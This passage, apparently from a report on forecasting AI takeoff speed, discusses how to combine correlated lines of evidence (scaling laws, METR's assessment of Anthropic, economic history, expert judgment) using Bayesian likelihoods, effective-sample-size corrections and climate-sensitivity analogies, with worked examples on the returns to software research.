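Overall forecasts of takeoff speed should be left out of the likelihoods unless an expert can describe private evidence well enough for others to judge its strength. Asking companies for the underlying facts, such as the growth in their research computing, would be even better.

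### What elicitation can supply

Experts can still help with parts of the calculation that data do not cover, such as the prior. But a panel that answered in the spring of 2026 had already seen years of benchmark results, so its answers could serve as a prior for METR's November assessment but not for earlier trends. To use all the AI evidence as likelihoods, an interviewer would have to ask experts what they would have believed without it. Few people can answer that reliably, so it would be wise to repeat the calculation with several priors.

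Experts can also judge structural uncertainty by weighting different models. With a 900-fold increase in research labor, software research becomes about 3 times as fast in one model discussed earlier and 30 times as fast in another. If software provides half of all progress and hardware continues at its old rate, the models predict about 2 and 15 years of progress in one year, before any further acceleration or slowdown. An expert who finds the models equally plausible should have a distribution with two peaks. If an interviewer asked only for a best guess, the expert might answer 5 or 6 years, which neither model predicts.

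Some inputs to the models have no historical data because they describe conditions that don't yet exist. They include the shortest useful training run, how much further software can improve, and the share of experiments that would still need to be nearly as large as a frontier model. Different people know about each of these. An engineer who runs large training jobs can probably judge the shortest useful run better than a well-known forecaster can, without needing an opinion about superintelligence.

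Growth in hardware is another such input. The institute's median expert expected the world's largest data centers to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, or about 17% more each year. Chips also become more efficient, so computing power would grow faster than data center capacity, but electricity might limit how much hardware could contribute during a takeoff.

Experts could estimate the likelihoods directly. An interviewer would ask how probable METR's finding would be if $v$ were going to be 2, and then if it were going to be 10, instead of asking for the probability of a fast takeoff. The answers would show whether experts interpret the evidence differently or only have different priors.

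Nobody can yet score these people on takeoff itself, and Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell who is well calibrated. But an interviewer can include questions that will have answers within months, and give more weight to people who do well on them. Erdil has made such predictions for 2027, including that AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store. Questions about research would be more relevant, such as how the proposed experiment that gives some projects eight times as many agents but no more chips will turn out.

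## Which streams of AI evidence are independent

Besides making forecasts, Ege Erdil co-wrote the paper on explosive economic growth, Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress in language models, the estimate of r for computer chess, and *GATE*, the source of Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61. Combining economic history, algorithmic trends, process models and expert opinion therefore means using his work four times. This does no harm if the errors in the four are unrelated, but the result would be misleading if one mistaken idea about research affected them all.

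### Shared data, shared assumptions and shared people

Two estimates are not independent if they use the same observations. For example, Brinsa reports a figure of 1.97 that METR derived from Anthropic's private data, so it cannot confirm Anthropic's similar estimate. Using each observation only once avoids this problem.

Estimates from separate data can still depend on the same assumption. Suppose there is a 50% chance that gains on benchmarks carry over to real research. If they do, a report of faster benchmark progress has a probability of 80% before a fast takeoff and 20% before a slow one. If they don't, the probability is 80% either way. One report favors fast takeoff by 80 to 50, or 1.6 to 1. Two reports favor it by only 1.9 to 1, and more reports can never raise the ratio above 2 to 1, because misleading benchmarks could have produced them all. Ten independent reports of the same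 strength would give a ratio of 110 to 1.

An analyst can handle a shared assumption by multiplying the likelihoods separately for each version $m$ of it and then averaging:

$$P(E_1, E_2 \mid v) = \sum_m P(m)\, P(E_1 \mid v, m)\, P(E_2 \mid v, m)$$

In *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, Sherwood and Forest (2024) recommend similar averaging when no solid argument rules out any of the approaches. They add that the result may need to be wider still, in case all the approaches share a fault. Climate researchers who relied on a single approach sometimes drew barely overlapping ranges from essentially the same evidence.

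Overlap is harder to correct for when the same people produce several lines of evidence, because their judgment can affect numbers that look like data. METR publishes time horizons, trials of developer productivity, the assessment of Anthropic and, in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study of expert forecasts. A blind spot among its staff could affect all four. But a common author is weaker evidence of dependence than a common dataset. Erdil argued that AI automation would cause explosive growth, yet his chess estimate has the lowest central value of r among those Tadepalli compares. His opinions evidently haven't pushed all his results in one direction.

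### How much a correlated source adds

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose $n$ estimates of $\log v$ have errors of the same variance $s^2$, and each pair of errors has the correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

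$$\frac{s^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

With independent errors the bracket would equal 1. The number of independent estimates that would give the same variance is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation between errors | 2 sources | 4 sources | 6 sources | Unlimited sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
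| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.1 |

Four streams correlated at 0.6 provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones, and a fifth would add only 0.04. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) likewise describes the contribution of one more correlated expert as usually very small. Adding one equally precise source with unrelated errors would raise the total from 1.4 to 2.4, a level that no number of additional sources correlated at 0.6 could reach.

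Experts' judgments often have correlations of 0.6 or above. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast annual advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports.

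Experts' forecasts can be this similar even when the experts disagree about which indicators matter most. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert takes a weighted average of the available indicators. Suppose two experts each rank five uncorrelated indicators and weight them in the proportions 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, but their rankings are uncorrelated with each other. Their forecasts still have a correlation of 0.82, before allowing for random errors of judgment. If the indicators themselves are correlated at 0.5, the correlation between the forecasts rises to 0.96. Two takeoff experts who disagree about whether benchmarks or revenue matter more could therefore make the same mistake.

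These numbers are correlations between forecasts, but the formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ requires correlations between errors. Good forecasters agree partly because they are right, so their errors may be less correlated than their forecasts. Nobody can measure the correlation between errors for takeoff speed, since no takeoff has happened. Even where some data exist, estimating correlations can add enough error to make a forecast worse. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* offers this as one explanation for why simpler methods often do well. Rough grades of dependence therefore make more sense here than precise coefficients.

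### When measurements agree or conflict

Two studies that reach the same answer can give a different answer when combined. *Probabilistic reasoning about measurements of equilibrium climate sensitivity* (Cooke and Wielicki, 2018) shows this by modeling what satellites might reveal about climate sensitivity after 30 years, with one instrument measuring temperature and another measuring how clouds affect reflected sunlight. Before any measurement, the mean estimate was 3.39°C. In one hypothetical case, either measurement alone raised it to 5.27°C, but both together raised it to 5.58°C. The prior assigns low probability to such high values, which pulls each estimate down, and two measurements can overcome more of that pull than one.

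The same thing would happen with $v$, the years of progress made in the fastest year. Agreement between studies justifies a more extreme estimate only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose the prior is centered on 2, and two studies each measure 8, with errors as large as the prior's spread on a logarithmic scale. Combining the prior with either study alone gives an estimate of 4. Combining it with both gives 5 if their errors are independent, 4.3 if the errors are correlated at 0.6, and still 4 if both studies used the same data.

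Conflicting measurements can also be informative. In another of Cooke and Wielicki's cases, the cloud measurement indicated a high sensitivity and the temperature measurement a low one, but combining them reduced the standard deviation from 1.24°C to 0.29°C. A single high reading from today's less accurate cloud instrument instead increased the standard deviation to 1.34°C, because the reading made the long upper tail of the prior more probable.

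These calculations assume that the analyst knows how large the instruments' errors are and that the errors are independent. Engineers can reasonably assume both because the instruments share almost no technology and would drift from different physical causes. AI researchers rarely know either, so conflict between their measurements can mean that someone has underestimated an error. The gap between METR's estimates for Anthropic's models and for all developers' models is a reason to widen the likelihood.

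### Overlaps in the trend data

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency depend on both scaling laws and computation trends, because researchers need to know how performance changes with scale and how much computation each model used. Suppose models improved in one year as much as they would have with twelve times the computation. If computation actually grew fourfold, algorithms contributed a factor of 3. If it grew fivefold, they contributed 2.4. An error in the estimate of computation growth therefore causes the opposite error in the estimate of algorithmic progress, and treating the two estimates as independent would exaggerate the uncertainty about total progress. The share due to algorithms would still be uncertain, which matters for forecasts of progress on fixed hardware.

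The scaling assumption can dominate the result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates how much compute recent algorithms save. The estimate comes from retraining older designs and extrapolating the comparisons to frontier scale. Tadepalli reports a total gain of 6,930-fold from 2012 to 2023, but changes whose benefit depends on scale accounted for a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only 2.6 without them.

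Tadepalli's simulation draws its six inputs independently, on the grounds that they come from unrelated data sources. However, two of the inputs, the growth of time horizons and the distribution of task lengths, come from METR's tasks. This keeps the two consistent, but both could be wrong if the tasks are unlike real research. METR scored the tasks on sixteen kinds of messiness found in real work, and the average was 3.2 out of 16. The effect on the simulation is probably small, since these two inputs account for little of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

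A more visible overlap is the growth of research staff, which Tadepalli divides into both efficiency growth and capability growth to get the two returns. With the other inputs at their central values, the results are:

| Annual growth of research staff | Efficiency returns | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (low end of Tadepalli's range) | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| 2.4-fold (central value) | 1.07 | 3.45 |
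| 3.2-fold (high end, which also counts computing for experiments) | 0.80 | 2.6 |

In the simulation, the efficiency condition held in 56% of draws and the capability condition in 85%. Both held in 49%, close to the 48% expected if they were independent. The shared input has little effect because its range is narrow compared with the other uncertainties, but that range could be too narrow. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew only about 23% a year, and using that figure would give returns of 4.4 and 14. A mistake of that size about who counts as a researcher would make both conditions look safely met at once.

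### Different benchmarks, same models

*METR Time Horizons* treats the Epoch Capabilities Index as a check on METR's trend, because both began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. The tests differ, but the models tested had gone through the same changes in training. Epoch AI points out that developers began using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing to run models within the same few months. WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, possibly because recent training had not focused on such conditions. If developers concentrate on the skills that benchmarks reward, several benchmarks can overstate research ability at once.

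Revenue is a more distinct indicator than another benchmark would be, but Todd attributes its apparent acceleration to Anthropic, whose own index also rose unusually fast. Anthropic's success could therefore explain both trends without any industry-wide acceleration.

Some forecasts also draw on time-horizon data. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists a new version of METR's horizon data among the reasons. Treating the new trend and the new forecast as independent evidence would count METR's revision twice.

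### Three methods with one answer

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated the same milestone in three ways: from time horizons, from coding uplift and from AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo wrote that the methods gave "basically the same answer, independently", and took this as some reason for more confidence.

The methods are less independent than they seem, because the forecasters put the estimates from each one into the same model of AI progress. The method mainly determined how capable an AI would have to be to reach the milestone. For the uplift method, Kokotajlo assumed that AI currently doubles programmers' speed, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubles every five months, and that the milestone requires a speedup of 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of May 2028. He drew on a METR trial, a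 survey of Anthropic's staff and an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt for the starting value. He chose the doubling time partly by deferring to Greenblatt and to Eli Lifland, one of his coauthors.

The revenue method also relied on judgment. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold annual growth. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project accepts that the forecasters may have subconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from a simple version of the uplift model before he set his inputs for the full one.

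The three forecasters' final medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. The forecasters shared a model and most of their data, so the gap of more than two years between the earliest and latest medians suggests that the choice of forecaster mattered more than the choice of method. These are forecasts of dates, but the group's takeoff forecasts come from the same model and people. Until recently, that model left out the time needed to retrain AI systems with new algorithms, which would have made takeoff look too fast whichever method set the starting date.

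### The equation from growth economics

Economic history has separate data, much of it from long before AI, but it shares some assumptions with models of AI research. The simplest of those models use the equation that Jones proposed for economic growth, and Tadepalli combines that equation with a task model that economists developed to study automation. If research doesn't follow a stable power law, conclusions from economic history and from the AI models could fail for the same reason.

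The elasticity of substitution between tasks also links the streams of evidence, because models of AI research borrow it from studies of the wider economy. Tadepalli cites three similar values from models of AI-driven growth (0.5, 0.61 and 0.67), but they share that origin, so they are not independent.

Some measurements inside companies also depend on economic theory. METR says Kwa's inference from code output to uplift rests on "standard economic modeling assumptions". Kwa's estimate barely changes with the elasticity of substitution between tasks, but converting uplift into a pace of progress also requires an elasticity of substitution between labor and computing.

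### Pair by pair

No study has measured the correlations between these streams, so the grades below are our own judgment. Low means the errors have a correlation of less than about 0.2 in either direction, medium means 0.2 to 0.5, and high means more than 0.5. Algorithmic progress here includes benchmark trends and time horizons. Process models have no row because they mainly convert other evidence into values of $v$.

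| Pair | Main shared source of error | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws and computation trends | What counts as training computation | Low |
| Scaling laws and algorithmic progress | Converting better performance into computation saved | High |
| Scaling laws and company measurements | The gain expected from larger training runs, used to identify what caused a speedup | Low |
| Scaling laws and economic history | The assumption that diminishing returns follow a stable power law | Low |
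| Scaling laws and expert judgment | Experts' belief that past scaling will continue to produce useful abilities | Medium |
| Computation trends and algorithmic progress | Dividing total progress between chips and software (errors in opposite directions) | High |
| Computation trends and company measurements | Unknown growth in computing for experiments | Medium |
| Computation trends and economic history | How easily investment can expand the supply of chips | Low |
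| Computation trends and expert judgment | Experts extrapolate the same published growth rates | Medium |
| Algorithmic progress and company measurements | Benchmarks that reward the skills developers train for | High |
| Algorithmic progress and economic history | Jones's equation and the measurement of research effort | Medium |
| Algorithmic progress and expert judgment | Experts' reliance on METR's time horizons | High |
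| Company measurements and economic history | Economy-wide elasticities applied to research | Low |
| Company measurements and expert judgment | Reports from the same companies and their staff | High |
| Economic history and expert judgment | Familiarity with the same theories of growth | Medium |

A few of these dependence grades could easily be wrong. Economic history and expert judgment would deserve a high grade if the experts are economists who derive their forecasts from growth models, but a low one if they are engineers unfamiliar with those models. Algorithmic progress and company measurements get a high grade because METR's main result comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Records of how researchers spend their time would have much less in common with benchmark trends.

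### What to multiply and what to merge

Scaling laws, computation trends and algorithmic progress should count as one line of evidence, because researchers need the first two to estimate the third. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled belongs in the same line. It covers more recent progress, but it uses the same kind of scale and has many of the same weaknesses.

Evidence about how research responds to AI labor can form a second line. It would include records of code output and researchers' time, figures for research computing, and experiments that vary the number of agents on a fixed number of chips. Staff surveys could add only a little, given the flaws METR found in Anthropic's February survey.

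An analyst can multiply the likelihoods from these two lines within each process model, using the same elasticity and growth in research computing for both, and then average across the models. Multiplying them directly would count a shared mistake about computing as two separate confirmations. If their errors still had a correlation of 0.3, the two lines would provide about as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones.

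Both lines also depend on the measured pace of progress between March 2024 and October 2025, the baseline that defines a year of past progress. If Anthropic's true pace in that period was 20% faster than its index shows, METR's acceleration factor falls from 1.9 to 1.6. Any other estimate of $v$ based on the same index falls in the same proportion. The calculation should therefore include the baseline as a single uncertain quantity that applies to both lines.

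Economic history should inform only the prior, since the process models already contain much of its theory. Expert judgment should inform the prior and the weights on competing models, except for any private evidence that others can assess. The two should not count as independent within the prior either, since some experts base their expectations on economic history.

Evidence moved into the prior still matters. Sherwood and Forest report that switching between two priors with serious supporters changed the limits of the estimated range for climate sensitivity as much as leaving out a line of evidence. Estimates of takeoff speed will probably depend on the prior even more, because they have only about one and a half independent lines of evidence.

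## Carrying out the combination

In 2020, climate scientists narrowed the likely range for climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.6–3.9°C by estimating how probable the combined evidence would be at each value. Nobody has done the same for takeoff speed. The nearest attempt is a forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project published on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. It uses only the runs of the group's existing simulation that agreed with METR.

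### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced the simulation, which has three stages. AI first learns to do all of a company's coding, then acquires research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), and finally does the research without people. At each moment,

$$\text{research effort} = \text{research taste} \times \text{experiment throughput}$$

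where throughput is the rate at which the company can run experiments. Research effort improves software according to Jones's equation, with $\beta$ again describing how quickly ideas get harder to find. Better software produces models with better taste, and the loop starts again.

Suppose research taste doubles $m$ times for each doubling of effective compute (training computation multiplied by software efficiency). Improvements in taste alone can then sustain an acceleration if $m > \beta$. With Lifland's settings, an early version of the model gave this a 38% chance, and the median run took five years to get from an Automated Coder to superintelligence.

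The November update is mostly about a milestone between those two, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company with such an AI would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The period for measuring $v$, the years of past progress made in the fastest year after full automation, starts roughly at this milestone. Lifland and colleagues estimated the milestone's date in several ways.

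| Method | Date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation follows its trend | Late 2027 |
| Each point on the capabilities index adds more uplift than the last, as it has recently | July or December 2027 |
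| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR | February 2027 |

They also cite a toy model by Tom Davidson, which gives a date in 2027 if a software intelligence explosion is possible. Most of these methods leave out the extra speed that further automation would bring, so their forecasts could be too slow. But the methods depend heavily on Anthropic's data, and staff may exaggerate their uplift, so the agreement among the five dates is much weaker evidence than it looks.

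### Keeping the runs that match

METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace. Lifland and colleagues therefore use a factor of 1.7, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. This figure surprised them, since in August even Daniel Kokotajlo, who made the group's most aggressive forecast, had put the probability of an AI-driven speedup of at least 1.7 by November below 4%.

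Each run of the simulation begins with a random draw of the parameters. The forecasters kept only the runs that matched a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 and looked at when those runs reached the milestone. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the forecast date for the milestone moved later. Most runs that reach 1.7 in November are still below 1.2 in May and climb more steeply after that, so the second condition removes many of the fastest runs.

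This is a simple form of Bayesian updating. The original runs represent the prior, and keeping or discarding a run gives it a likelihood of one or zero. The advantage over adjusting parameters by hand is that the method updates all of them together. In the median surviving run, for example, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That value follows from the match with METR and was not set by hand.

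But a likelihood of one or zero treats 1.7 as if METR had measured it exactly, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall factor of 1.3 or 3. As a rough calculation, suppose the prior for the AI-driven speedup has a median of 1.2 and a 4% chance of values above 1.7, and that METR's estimate has a standard error of 0.3 in natural logarithms. Updating on the estimate raises the median only to 1.3 and the chance of a speedup above 1.7 only to 7%. A forecaster who believed the August model should have concluded that METR's estimate was probably too high.

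The August model may instead have been wrong. If a rival model had given a 20% chance to a speedup of at least 1.7, METR's finding would be about five times as likely under the rival as under the August model, and someone who began with equal confidence in both would now give the August model a 17% probability of being right. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in their model but could not reach strong conclusions. Filtering cannot replace that search, because every surviving run uses the same equations.

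METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a rival set of equations with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It criticizes the larger model for being too sensitive to the parameter that describes whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, which could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The August version of the larger model reduced this sensitivity by relying less on time horizons, but many inputs still rested on judgment. In the spring, Kokotajlo had cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. With horizons doubling every four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

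### What the update leaves out

A full combination would give each kind of evidence its own likelihood and show how the result changes when that evidence is left out. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report influenced them more than anything else, so the most useful test would be to leave it out. Their August forecasts give a rough idea of the result. In August, Kokotajlo gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, but by November the whole group thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Most of the case for 2027 therefore seems to depend on METR's assessment of one company.

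Other evidence pointed to slower progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the pace predicted in their 2025 scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. METR's finding, by contrast, put the AI-driven speedup five months ahead of the same scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario's time horizons were 111 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work. These comparisons measure different things, so all of them could be accurate. But a forecaster who conditions only on the AI-driven speedup uses the comparison most favorable to a fast takeoff.

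The figure of 1.7 is also open to dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that part of the speedup came from extra computing for experiments. If Anthropic had twice as much computing for experiments as the earlier trend would predict, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no change in AI's help. Dividing 1.7 by 1.24 leaves a factor of about 1.4 for AI labor. A filter set to 1.4 would keep far more ordinary runs.

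Tadepalli also tests the uplift that such a speedup requires. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experimental computing to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's computing to use the newest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By the same formula, this implies an uplift of about 1.3. The answer understates AI's total contribution, since GPT-5.2 was already useful, and OpenAI's researchers may get less from AI than Anthropic's do. Even so, 1.3 and 7 are too far apart for a forecaster to use only one of them.

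The November update goes furthest beyond its evidence in predicting what happens after research is automated. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Tadepalli points out that METR examined only AI research, so its findings cannot show whether AI will gain other skills quickly or will first need data from outside the companies.

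### A worked example

A small calculation can include the tests that the November update lacks. It uses $r$, the returns to software research, because researchers have published several estimates of it, although $r$ is only one of the inputs needed to estimate $v$. *The numbers are illustrative. They show how the method behaves and are not a forecast.*

Suppose three studies each put $r$ at 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.45 in $\ln r$. That is close to the uncertainty in Tadepalli's estimate for language models. If each pair of errors has the correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ studies has the standard deviation

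$$s_n = 0.45\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

and the 95% range runs from $1.2\,e^{-1.96 s_n}$ to $1.2\,e^{1.96 s_n}$. With three independent studies, $s_3$ is 0.26. With a correlation of 0.7, it is 0.40, barely better than a single study.

The table starts with a prior that is flat in $\ln r$, and every row after the second assumes a correlation of 0.7. The last column converts the range for $r$ into the time software efficiency takes to double ten times. The conversion uses Davidson and Houlden's median settings: a doubling time of three months before automation, an eightfold initial speedup and a $p$ of 0.3.

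| Evidence and prior | Median r | 95% range for r | Chance that r exceeds 1 | Months for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One study | 1.2 | 0.50–2.9 | 66% | 2.2–12 |
| Three independent studies | 1.2 | 0.72–2.0 | 76% | 2.5–5.5 |
| Three correlated studies | 1.2 | 0.55–2.6 | 67% | 2.2–9.2 |
| Skeptical prior | 0.91 | 0.49–1.7 | 39% | 2.6–12 |
| Optimistic prior | 1.3 | 0.71–2.4 | 81% | 2.3–5.7 |
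| Highest study dropped | 0.98 | 0.43–2.2 | 48% | 2.4–17 |
| Lowest study dropped | 1.5 | 0.65–3.3 | 82% | 2.1–6.5 |
| Heavy tails | 1.2 | 0.37–3.9 | 65% | 2.1–30 |

Someone who wrongly treated the correlated studies as independent would report an upper limit of 2.0 for $r$ instead of 2.6. The choice of prior matters more. The skeptical prior has a median of 0.6 and the optimistic one has a median of 1.5. The skeptical prior might suit a person who takes the economy-wide return of 0.32 seriously. Both have a standard deviation of 0.5 in $\ln r$, which is wide enough for the data to shift them. After seeing the same three studies, the skeptic gives a 39% chance that $r$ exceeds 1 and the optimist gives 81%.

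Dropping one of three identical studies would hardly change the result, so that test uses studies with different values: 0.8, 1.2 and 1.8, which resemble the published estimates for chess, computer vision and language models, respectively. Together they still give a median of 1.2. Dropping the highest lowers the chance that $r$ exceeds 1 to below half, and dropping the lowest raises it above 80%. That chance therefore depends on whether chess is a good analogue for AI research.

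If the errors in the three values had a correlation of 0.7, three studies of the same quantity would differ this much only about one time in twenty. Either the correlation is lower, or chess and language models have different returns. If the returns differ, averaging them does not estimate the return for AI research, and the range should be wider to allow for the difference between fields.

The last row allows for structural uncertainty by assigning a 20% chance that the usual equation is wrong. In that case, $\ln r$ keeps the same median but has a standard deviation of 1. The chance that $r$ exceeds 1 barely changes, but the chance that it exceeds 3 rises from about 1% to 4–5%. Widening the distribution for $r$ is only a partial remedy, because if experiments have to grow along with frontier models, progress on fixed hardware can stall whatever the value of $r$. An analyst would need a separate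 model for that possibility.

### From r to time

The shortest time for ten doublings is about two months in every row. With these settings, ten doublings would take 4.7 times as long as the first one, or a little under two months, even if $r$ were infinite. Better evidence about $r$ would therefore mainly change the slow end of the range.

The fast end of the forecast depends on the initial speedup. If $r$ lies in the range for three correlated studies, ten doublings take 9 to 37 months with an initial speedup of 2, the lowest Davidson and Houlden consider, and 17 days to ten weeks with 32, the highest. The time therefore varies by a factor of up to 16 with the initial speedup and about 4 with $r$. Measuring how much faster research goes with far more AI labor on the same chips would narrow the forecast more than a fourth estimate of $r$.

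Converting $r$ into $v$ is harder. If hardware keeps adding half a year of progress each year, an $r$ of 0.55 gives about 1.9 years of progress in the first year after full automation. A constant $r$ of 1.2 gives no finite answer, because infinitely many doublings fit into eleven months. Real progress would slow long before that, as AI used up the possible improvements or reached the shortest useful training run. An upper limit on $v$ has to come from those two constraints, and nobody has measured either well.

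### What would have to be wrong

Another way to use several kinds of evidence is to pick an extreme value and list everything that would have to be wrong for that value to be true. Part of the climate result came from this reasoning. Sherwood and Forest attribute the increase in the lower limit to the combined weight of the evidence against low values. For the upper limit, they note that high values are hard to get from known processes and imply more warming since the last ice age than the records show.

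For AI, take $v$ above 10 as very fast. Ten years of progress in one year would require several things:

- Scarce computing does little to hold back abundant labor. An elasticity of 0.61 between the two would allow only about 2 years of progress in a year.
- Companies learn more and more from small experiments, or find some other way to test many more ideas on the same chips.
- Training runs become much shorter. Forethought's estimates of how long retraining would stretch an explosion leave only a few spare months in the year.
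- Returns stay high while AI uses up what would once have been a decade of ideas.
- Skills outside AI research improve without waiting for new data from the outside world.

None of these is absurd, and no measurement contradicts any of them. The strongest evidence against a very fast takeoff is the elasticity of 0.61, which economists estimated for the wider economy. Mowshowitz's summary of METR's findings shows no sign of strong diminishing returns so far. But Davidson always considered it most plausible that computing would become a constraint later, and METR's evidence does not rule that out. The list makes a $v$ above 10 look hard to reach but does not refute it.

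A very slow takeoff, with $v$ below 1.5, has to overcome more direct evidence:

- The doubling METR found at Anthropic is mostly an artifact, or it fades before AI takes over the rest of the research.
- Full automation adds even less than an elasticity of 0.61 would allow. Davidson expects it to make progress two to three times as fast without any further acceleration.
- Returns to AI research resemble the economy's 0.32 more than the values of 0.8 and above that researchers have found for software, or growth in hardware nearly stops.

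Some of these possible errors also offset each other. Davidson notes that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up has to explain why. Someone who doubts that AI labor caused the speedup should think it more likely that AI research has become easier, which would strengthen the feedback loop.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the items are independent. If the three items on the second list were independent and each had a 20% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be less than 1%. But if there is a 10% chance that benchmarks have misled everyone badly enough to make all three true, the chance of all three is at least 10%. Misleading benchmarks are therefore the main threat to the case against a very slow takeoff.

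### A moving target

The most basic objection to the method is that $r$ may change before anyone has measured it well. Climate sensitivity stays roughly fixed while scientists study it, but AI research changes every few months.

Climate scientists have a milder version of this problem. Sherwood and Forest explain that clouds respond differently to past and future warming, so the historical record is a less reliable guide than it once seemed. Scientists kept using it but allowed for the difference. An AI forecaster can likewise widen the uncertainty on older evidence. If $\ln r$ drifts at random with a standard deviation of 0.3 a year, the standard deviation of a three-year-old study grows from 0.45 to 0.69, and its 95% range widens from 0.50–2.9 to 0.31–4.6. The study then gets less than half the weight it would have if it were new.

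This reply works only for gradual change. If full automation alters research abruptly, any allowance for drift estimated from earlier years will be too small. Analysts can include such a break as another form of structural uncertainty, but they will largely have to guess its size.

### Evidence that companies withhold

The people who know most about the feedback loop have commercial reasons to keep quiet, as Anthropic's redactions show. Companies could also publish only flattering figures. A high measured speedup is weaker evidence if the company would have withheld a low one.

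METR reduced this problem by negotiating the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It could also publish likelihoods, which are its staff's estimates of how probable the redacted evidence would be if the true acceleration factor were 1.3, 2 or 3. Outsiders could use those three numbers in Bayes' rule, and publishing them would reveal almost nothing about how Anthropic trains its models. Outsiders would still have to trust METR's judgment, and several groups with the same access would be better than one.

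### Decisions that change the outcome

Governments or companies could slow AI development, so forecasting what will happen partly means forecasting politics. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz makes this point about the November forecasts. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says a pause or an agreement among the companies would push the dates back.

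The usual solution is to make the forecast conditional. Climate sensitivity is the warming that would follow if carbon dioxide doubled, whether or not people let it double. Similarly, Lifland and colleagues stated in August that they assume in their forecasts that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. An estimate of $v$ should carry the same condition, which would make it useful to the people deciding whether to slow down. However, a slowdown would leave the forecast untested. If $v$ turned out to be 1.5 after governments had restricted training runs, nobody could tell whether an estimate of 5 had been wrong.

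### False precision

A range with two decimal places can make guesses look like measurements. In climate science, Sherwood and Forest judge that several studies published after the 2020 estimate of 2.6–3.9°C claimed narrower ranges by ignoring structural uncertainty, often choosing one plausible approach and leaving out the others. They recommend that a probability describe what a person really expects and would bet a lot of money on, rather than what follows from a chosen set of assumptions. By that standard, most published intervals for $r$ are too narrow, because they leave out the chance that the equation is wrong.

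Mowshowitz warns that slight changes in the rate of acceleration can dramatically change forecast dates, and asks whether forecasters should be so sensitive to a few points on Anthropic's graph. The same warning applies to any single range for $v$, so it would be more honest to publish the whole table, with a row for each prior and each missing line of evidence, than to pick one row as the answer.

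Informal judgment has the same weaknesses, though, and they are harder to see. Tadepalli complains that people's reactions to the METR report were "suspiciously asymmetric". Writing down likelihoods in advance makes such asymmetry harder. In the earlier example, METR's finding of a doubling raised a forecaster's probability of fast takeoff from 50% to 57%. With the same likelihoods, a report of no doubling would have lowered it to 33%. The forecaster has good reason to accept the rise to 57% only if they would also have accepted the drop to 33%.
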